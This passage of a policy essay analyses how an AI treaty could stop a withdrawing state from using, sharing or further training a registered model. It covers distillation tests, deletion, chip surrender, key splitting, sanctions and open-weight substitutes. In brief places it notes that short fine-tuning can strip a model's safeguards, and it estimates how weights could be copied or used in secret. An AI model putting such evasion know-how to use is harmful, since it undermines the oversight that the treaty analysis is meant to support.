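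State A might also have distilled an open-weight model such as gpt-oss-120B, which the treaty does not restrict after exit. If that model and the registered model were trained on much of the same text, models distilled from them could be very hard to tell apart. Similar scores on standard tests should therefore never be enough to trigger the presumption. The suspected model's answers would have to resemble the registered model's more closely than they resemble those of a good range of other models, including State A's other models and the open-weight models it might have distilled.

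State A would then have to use the new model's training records to clear it. Inspectors could check the records with partial reruns and with the data-order test by Kuditipudi and colleagues. Neither check would rule out further training on undeclared data, so inspectors would need checkpoints up to the final version.

A large laboratory can keep such records easily. A university group might not have them, and it could lose the use of an honest model because it had thrown away old checkpoints. The rule should therefore require State A to tell its developers before exit which records to keep, and should exempt models too weak to matter. It also needs a time limit:

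> 8. The treaty body may presume a breach of paragraph 7 if a test agreed before exit shows that a model deployed within two years of exit resembles a covered model more closely than it resembles independent models. The presumption ends if the withdrawing State shows from its training records that it did not select the covered model's outputs.

The presumption is much fairer if the treaty has kept chips scarce. With only 16 chips at the same speed, State A would need about four years to repeat its original training run, but it could train the 10-billion-parameter student on saved answers in a little over two days. If State A then deployed a model close to the old one's ability a few months after leaving, that would be good evidence that it had trained the model on saved answers. The same model would be only weak evidence of this if State A had 1,000 chips.

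## Enforcing restrictions on weights that can be copied

The illustrative clause now covers copies, modified versions and models trained on a restricted model's outputs, but State A still has the files. The fifth premise is that other states can notice a breach after the inspectors have left. The sixth is that a breach would harm State A more than the model benefits it. Both premises hold fairly well if State A uses the model in a public service, but poorly if its government uses the model secretly.

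### What it takes to copy and run the model

State A can copy its 1,000 GB of weights over a 10-gigabit link in about 13 minutes, without needing fuel, a factory or a specialist.

Running the model takes more equipment, though not much. The draft by Scher and colleagues leaves 16 H100s unmonitored. These have 1,280 GB of memory, just enough for State A's model. If the chips together produced 1,000 tokens per second, they would generate about 86 million tokens a day, or 10,000 for each of 8,600 officials. They would draw roughly 20 kilowatts, 1/500 of the 10 megawatts at which satellites reliably detect a data centre.

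A public service would need many more chips. Serving ten million users 2,000 tokens each per day would take 20 billion tokens a day, or about 3,700 chips at the same speed. Controls on large clusters can therefore prevent mass deployment, but State A could still supply a ministry.

### Witnessed deletion

The other members might ask State A to erase the model before leaving the treaty. To confirm that the declared copies were gone, inspectors would check the hash of each one against the register, then watch officials overwrite or destroy the drives.

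They would learn almost nothing about hidden copies. The standard rule for updating a belief on new evidence is:

new odds of a hidden copy = old odds × P(deletion if there is one) / P(deletion if there isn't)

Suppose the inspectors think there is a 30% chance that State A has a hidden copy. State A would almost certainly delete the declared copies whether or not it had a hidden one, so the deletion should leave the inspectors' estimate at about 30%. A refusal would look suspicious, but a state with a hidden copy has no reason to refuse.

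A complete access log would be better evidence. But State A could have copied the weights in any 13-minute period that the log missed, and the 28 months between registration and exit contain about 92,000 periods of that length. It could also have copied the weights before it registered the model.

Short-notice inspections would not stop State A from moving the weights. The draft allows up to 20 challenge inspections a year in one country, if the United States and China both approve, and gives the inspected state 24 hours to open the site. Officials may search people and vehicles leaving during that time, which would catch chips being removed by lorry, but State A needs less than a hundredth of that time to send the file elsewhere over a network.

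Witnessed destruction works better for things that are hard to duplicate. Scher and colleagues note that parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention declared 97 production facilities and have verifiably destroyed most of them. Under their draft, a broken AI chip counts as working until the treaty body certifies its destruction. A certificate for a model file would be much less informative because it would cover only one copy.

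Deletion still has some value because it leaves fewer copies to steal and fewer staff with access to the weights. Also, if State A has declared that it kept no copy, investigators who later find one can prove a breach without showing that anyone used it.

### After publication

Once State A or anyone else publishes the weights, the other members cannot get them back. Those members could order hosting sites to remove the weights, which would slow casual users, but people who already had copies could pass them on directly.

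Scher and colleagues accept this for models published before their agreement, and aim only to prevent large modifications, because these need many chips. If they ran as fast as State A's chips, 16 H100s would take about six months to reach the draft's cap of 10^23 FLOP on further training. Inspectors cannot police small modifications, since the same 16 chips could fine-tune State A's model on 100 million tokens in about 80 minutes. Fine-tuning on that scale may be enough to remove a model's safeguards. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* notes that the safeguards on open models are easy to bypass because nobody controls access.

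Penalties for publication can therefore work only if they are threatened in advance, because once State A has published the weights, there is nothing it can stop doing to get the penalties lifted. Its main reason not to publish may be that its rivals would get the model too. This matters less if State A has lost most of its chips and can no longer make much use of the model itself, so taking away its chips may make publication slightly more tempting.

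### Article XV of the draft by Scher and colleagues

The agreement that Scher and colleagues drafted has no end date. Under Article XV, a party may withdraw if it decides that extraordinary events related to the agreement have jeopardised its supreme interests. It must give the treaty body 12 months' notice.

During those 12 months, the departing state must help the treaty body and the members of the executive council, initially the United States and China, certify that it will be unable to "develop, train, post-train, or deploy dangerous AI systems" after it leaves. Dangerous systems include superintelligence and any system above the agreement's thresholds. The state must also permanently disable every cluster larger than 16 H100s or move it, under supervision, out of the country and into council-approved control. The same applies to other assets that could help someone build superintelligence,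 such as equipment for making advanced chips.

*Article XV*, a version of the text on the website of the 2025 superintelligence book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, leaves the supervision to the treaty body alone. State A might find that easier to accept than handing its chips to a place approved by two great powers.

Article XV would make a post-exit restriction much more useful, because with only 16 chips State A would need about four years instead of 23 days to train a replacement for its registered model. But State A would still have the weights and enough chips to run them, so nobody could honestly certify that it was unable to deploy the model, only that it could not do so on a large scale.

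If State A refused to give up its chips, it would be breaking the agreement while still a party. The council could then order more monitoring, require State A to surrender the chips, call for sanctions or recommend the use of force. Scher and colleagues say that these exit duties go beyond anything they readily found in earlier treaties. They also acknowledge that penalties did not stop North Korea.

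The cost of leaving would also depend on how many chips a country has. At about $500,000 for 16 H100s, State A's 1,000 chips are worth roughly $31 million. A country with a million such chips would have to give up roughly $31 billion worth, and would probably be powerful enough to refuse. Another article lets the council limit annual chip production, partly so that no member can stockpile chips before it withdraws.

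The notes to the draft suggest three stronger mechanisms that parties could add:

- American and Chinese officials could install shut-off switches in each other's clusters, so that either side could permanently disable the other's chips.
- New chips could contain locks that need regular approval from several parties. If a state left, the others would stop renewing its licences.
- Parties could put important data centres in third countries, which could confiscate or destroy them after a withdrawal.

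The switches seem the riskiest, because either government might use them in an unrelated crisis, and a hacker who gained control of them could do lasting damage. An expiring licence is less drastic, since the others can renew it if they made a mistake. But both disable chips and leave the weights intact, so State A could load its model onto older chips that had neither.

### Four months' notice or twelve

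Finke recommends only four months' notice of withdrawal, so that members can react before an outsider finishes a new data centre. Finke notes that the fastest planned gigawatt-scale data centre will take 12 months to build. Finke assumes that members cannot reliably prevent or predict an outsider's growth in computing power, and would leave out the withdrawal clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI.

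Existing treaties provide little guidance on how much notice a state should have to give before withdrawing. Finke lists notice periods of three months for the Biological Weapons Convention, six months for the 1991 Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty, a year for the Paris Agreement on climate change and two years for the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty.

Twelve months is better for enforcing a post-exit restriction because inspectors need time to find chips and supervise their removal, and the model becomes less valuable while they work. If the computation needed for a given capability keeps falling threefold each year, eight extra months would roughly halve the computation a developer needed to match State A's model. That helps the other members only if they have access to newer models, which the draft's limits on research are partly meant to prevent.

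A treaty could in principle use both periods, releasing State A from the training cap after four months and keeping inspectors in the country for twelve. This combination would not work alongside Article XV, because State A could hardly compete with an outsider after surrendering its chips. The underlying disagreement is over the purpose of withdrawal, which Finke treats as a response that members may legitimately need and Scher and colleagues treat as a step that could set off a race to superintelligence.

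Drafters could also make the exit date depend on what the departing state has done. Under the 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, a state that is at war when its 12-month notice period ends stays bound until the war is over. An AI treaty could keep State A bound until the treaty body had certified the removal of its chips. The body would need a deadline, because otherwise the United States or China could keep State A in the treaty indefinitely by refusing to certify.

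### Weights held abroad, split or tied to chips

The treaty could prevent State A from ever having a usable copy of the weights, which would avoid the need to recover them at exit. State A would train the model in a data centre in State B and use it over a network, and State B would end the service if State A left the treaty. Companies already rent computing this way, so the technology is mature.

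The arrangement has to begin before training starts, because State A could have kept a copy of any model trained on its own computers. State A would also have to trust State B not to steal the model or read the questions State A sends to it. Few defence ministries would accept that, although a health service might.

Another approach is to split control of the weights between several custodians. State A would encrypt the file with a secret number, the key, and erase the original. It could then split the key using a method that the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979. The method uses a straight line that crosses the vertical axis at the key, and each custodian gets one point on the line. If the key is 7 and the line is y = 7 + 3x, three custodians might receive (1, 10), (2, 13) and (3, 16). Any two can work out the line and recover the 7. One custodian alone learns nothing about the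 key, because a line through a single point can cross the axis anywhere. Real systems use much larger numbers and a different kind of arithmetic.

This is a mature way to store a secret, but it does not protect a model in use. Chips need the actual weights to produce answers, so whoever controls the chips then may be able to copy them. Researchers have methods for computing on data that stays split or encrypted, but these are still far too slow for a model of State A's size. Splitting the key therefore best suits an archived copy, such as one deposited with the treaty body.

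The treaty could also tie the weights to particular hardware. The weights would stay encrypted except inside approved chips, each holding a key that the chip's owner could not read. A copy of the weights would be unusable without those chips. Nvidia's H100 already has a mode meant to protect data from whoever runs the server, but Baker and colleagues doubt that current chips could withstand a determined state.

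Scher and colleagues rely on a 2024 estimate by Aarne, Fist and Withers that secure on-chip controls would take two to five years to develop, with weaker versions available within months. Getting new chips with these controls into use might take another four years, though Scher and colleagues hope that engineers could refit existing chips in one or two years.

That estimate assumes that a state would tamper with its chips in secret and would face serious consequences if caught. After State A leaves, its engineers could take the chips apart without facing inspections, so a lock that was good enough during membership might soon fail. The chips that State A has to give up when it leaves should therefore include the approved ones.

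### Sanctions, chips and market bans

A penalty deters a breach only if State A can avoid it by complying. The draft presumes that members will refuse to sell AI chips to any non-member, so State A would lose its supply on leaving, whether or not it obeyed the clause. In the condition that p × C must exceed V, C therefore includes only what State A would lose because of the breach itself. If the other members impose every available penalty when State A leaves, they will have none left to enforce the restriction.

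Members could let State A keep some benefits for as long as it left its registered models alone. One is renting monitored chips in member states, which the draft does not stop non-members from doing, although it mentions that members could forbid it. Another might be the use of foreign AI services.

Sanctions can cover trade, bank accounts, companies and travel by individual officials. They work best if many countries join in, which usually requires evidence that governments can show to one another. But a member that learned of a breach from a spy might be unwilling to reveal how it knew.

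Cutting off a state's chip supply would gradually weaken a large public AI service, since AI chips usually stay in use for only a few years. This could work against most countries because the supply chain depends on a few companies. Scher and colleagues say that TSMC in Taiwan makes around 90% of the most advanced logic chips, and that only the Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines needed for them. But China is building its own supply chain, and any state could store spares for a hidden set of 16 chips.

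Members could also ban products that use the restricted model. Importers would have to declare which model a product relied on, and regulators could compare the product's answers with the registered fingerprint. A ban would affect a software company with customers abroad but not State A's army, and it would not stop people from using published weights. In January 2025 Italy's data protection authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italian users' data, but anyone in Italy could still download the company's open weights and run them privately.

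### Protective Actions

Article XII of the draft by Scher and colleagues lets members take "Protective Actions" against any state, including one that has left the treaty. These include sabotage by cyberattack, seizure of chip clusters and military strikes on AI hardware. A member needs credible evidence that the target is trying to develop or deploy superintelligence, or is about to. The action must be necessary and proportionate. Except in an emergency, milder measures must be tried first, such as sanctions or an appeal to the UN Security Council.

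The acting state must publicly explain what it is attacking and when it will stop. It may not use the threat as an excuse to take territory or change a government. The executive council reviews each action afterwards, and the other members agree not to retaliate.

State A's use of its registered model would not meet this test. The draft defines superintelligence as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity, and nobody suspects that a model trained with 8 × 10^23 FLOP can do that. Under the draft, a developer that exceeds the training limits without permission is presumed to be aiming at superintelligence. A new run above 10^24 FLOP could therefore lead to Protective Actions, but a short fine-tuning run or a ministry's use of the old model could not.

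Drafters should probably leave this gap open. Bombing a data centre because officials had used a three-year-old model would be grossly disproportionate, and would not destroy copies held elsewhere. The legal basis is also doubtful, because the draft relies on Article 51 of the UN Charter, which allows self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and states disagree about how far it allows force before an attack. After leaving, State A would not accept that it was bound by the members' promise not to retaliate.

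### Which breaches others would notice

The three restricted acts are deployment, sharing and further training. Each has a form that outsiders can easily see and one that they probably cannot.

| Act | Visibility | Likely evidence | Available pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment as a public service | High | Customers, advertising, tests of its answers | Market bans, sanctions, loss of rented chips |
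| Deployment in secret by the government | Very low | Whistleblowers, intelligence, leaked files | Sanctions, if members can show their evidence |
| Sharing by publication | High | The published file and its hash | Punishment, but no way to recall the copies |
| Sharing privately with an ally | Low | Intelligence, or a copy found in the other country | Sanctions on both states |
| Further training by short fine-tuning | Very low | A modified version that leaks or goes on sale | The same as for deploying or sharing that version |
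| Further training in a large run | Moderate to high | Chip purchases, electricity use, satellite images | Loss of chips, and Protective Actions above the draft's limits |

For a public service, the chance of discovery, p, is close to 1, so a penalty slightly larger than State A's gain is enough. For secret use, suppose others have a 5% chance of discovering it each year. Over the five years of the clause, p is 1 − 0.95^5, or about 23%, so the penalty has to be more than 4.4 times the gain. If the model gives State A an important military advantage, no realistic penalty may be large enough.

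Scher and colleagues also find that it is much easier to verify that nobody is training a new model than that nobody is using an existing one for dangerous work. Training currently needs much faster connections between chips than use does, so inspectors can prevent training and still allow use by limiting the cables between chips. No similar limit would stop State A from running one particular model on chips it may lawfully use for others.

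Secret use becomes harder to hide as more people use the model. Suppose each user independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of telling an outsider in any year. The chance that at least one of them does is then about 18% a year with 2,000 users and 0.5% with 50. A government that wants to keep the secret has to restrict the model to a small, trusted group, so it gets less out of the model than it would by using it openly.

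### The burden on honest states

Critics of an unverifiable duty argue that it burdens only honest states, which will tell their staff to stop using the model while states that don't respect their treaties keep using it and gain an advantage. An honest state also cannot prove that it has no hidden copy if a rival accuses it of keeping one.

The Biological Weapons Convention shows that this is a serious problem. It has 189 parties and no inspection system. Finke notes that Boris Yeltsin, as Russian president, admitted a violation. The United States still accuses Russia and North Korea of breaking the convention, and Russia accuses the United States. No party has ever withdrawn, perhaps because a state can violate the convention without leaving it.

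However, a clear breach gives other states legal grounds to act. Goldschmidt made this argument for permanent nuclear safeguards. International law lets a state respond to a breach with countermeasures, such as suspending trade benefits that it would otherwise owe. Without the clause, State A could lawfully sell access to its registered model the day after it left, and a member that suspended those benefits in response might itself be breaking the law. A secret military programme would also be legal, so a whistleblower who revealed it would not be exposing a breach.

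The legal argument is convincing for public services and publication, where others will have evidence of a breach. It is much weaker for secret use, since legal grounds do little for states that never learn of a breach. A ban on secret use is still worth including because it limits how widely a cheating government can use the model, and leaving it out would make every military use lawful. But the remaining members should not reduce their defences on the assumption that State A has complied.

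They could also make it easier for an honest state to comply, for example by hosting its listed civilian services abroad. How much the state still loses by complying depends on which other models it can use.

### Open-weight substitutes

Restricting State A's own model achieves little if State A can download an equally good one. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated that the best open-weight models lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months between January and late May 2026. Its earlier estimate for January 2023 to October 2025 was three months.

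The estimate uses Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. For each day, the researchers found the latest date on which the leading model was not significantly better than that day's best open-weight model. On a stricter test, which requires the open-weight model to have the higher score, the lag was six months. For example, Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scored 151.6. That was above GPT-5 (150.0, August 2025) but below Gemini 3 Pro (153.5, November 2025), so it was about five months behind on the stricter test.

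Epoch thinks the true gap may be larger. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, possibly because their developers focus on the public ones, and closed developers do not always release their best models. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Doubling Epoch's figures gives 8 to 12 months, still far less than the 28 months between State A's registration and its exit.

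The lag also varies by skill. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, found that the open-weight GLM-5.2 was 4 to 7 months behind the leading closed models in cyber tasks, compared with 6 to 10 months in its earlier tests. CAISI, a US government centre that tests AI models, judged GLM-5.2 "still significantly less capable" than the strongest closed American models. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the cyber lag of GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, at 6 to 7 months. Epoch also reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks, for about $1,000 each, before users received the updates.

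These figures come from a period when no treaty limited training. Epoch AI estimates that developers used about 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train Kimi K2.5 and 4.2 × 10^24 for DeepSeek-V3.2, both well above the cap of 10^24 in the draft by Scher and colleagues. Under that draft, nobody could lawfully train their successors, so open-weight models would stop catching up in the same way. Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 would remain available, though, and their developers used at least five times as much computation as State A did. State A's model would be worth restricting only if better methods or special data had made it more capable than these models in at least one important skill.

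Substitutes also affect deterrence, because V becomes the advantage State A's model has over the best one it can freely download. A smaller penalty is then enough to deter violations, but the restriction also protects less. The treaty body should compare the models at the time of exit and test dangerous skills separately, since a model with an ordinary overall score might still be unusually good at finding software vulnerabilities.
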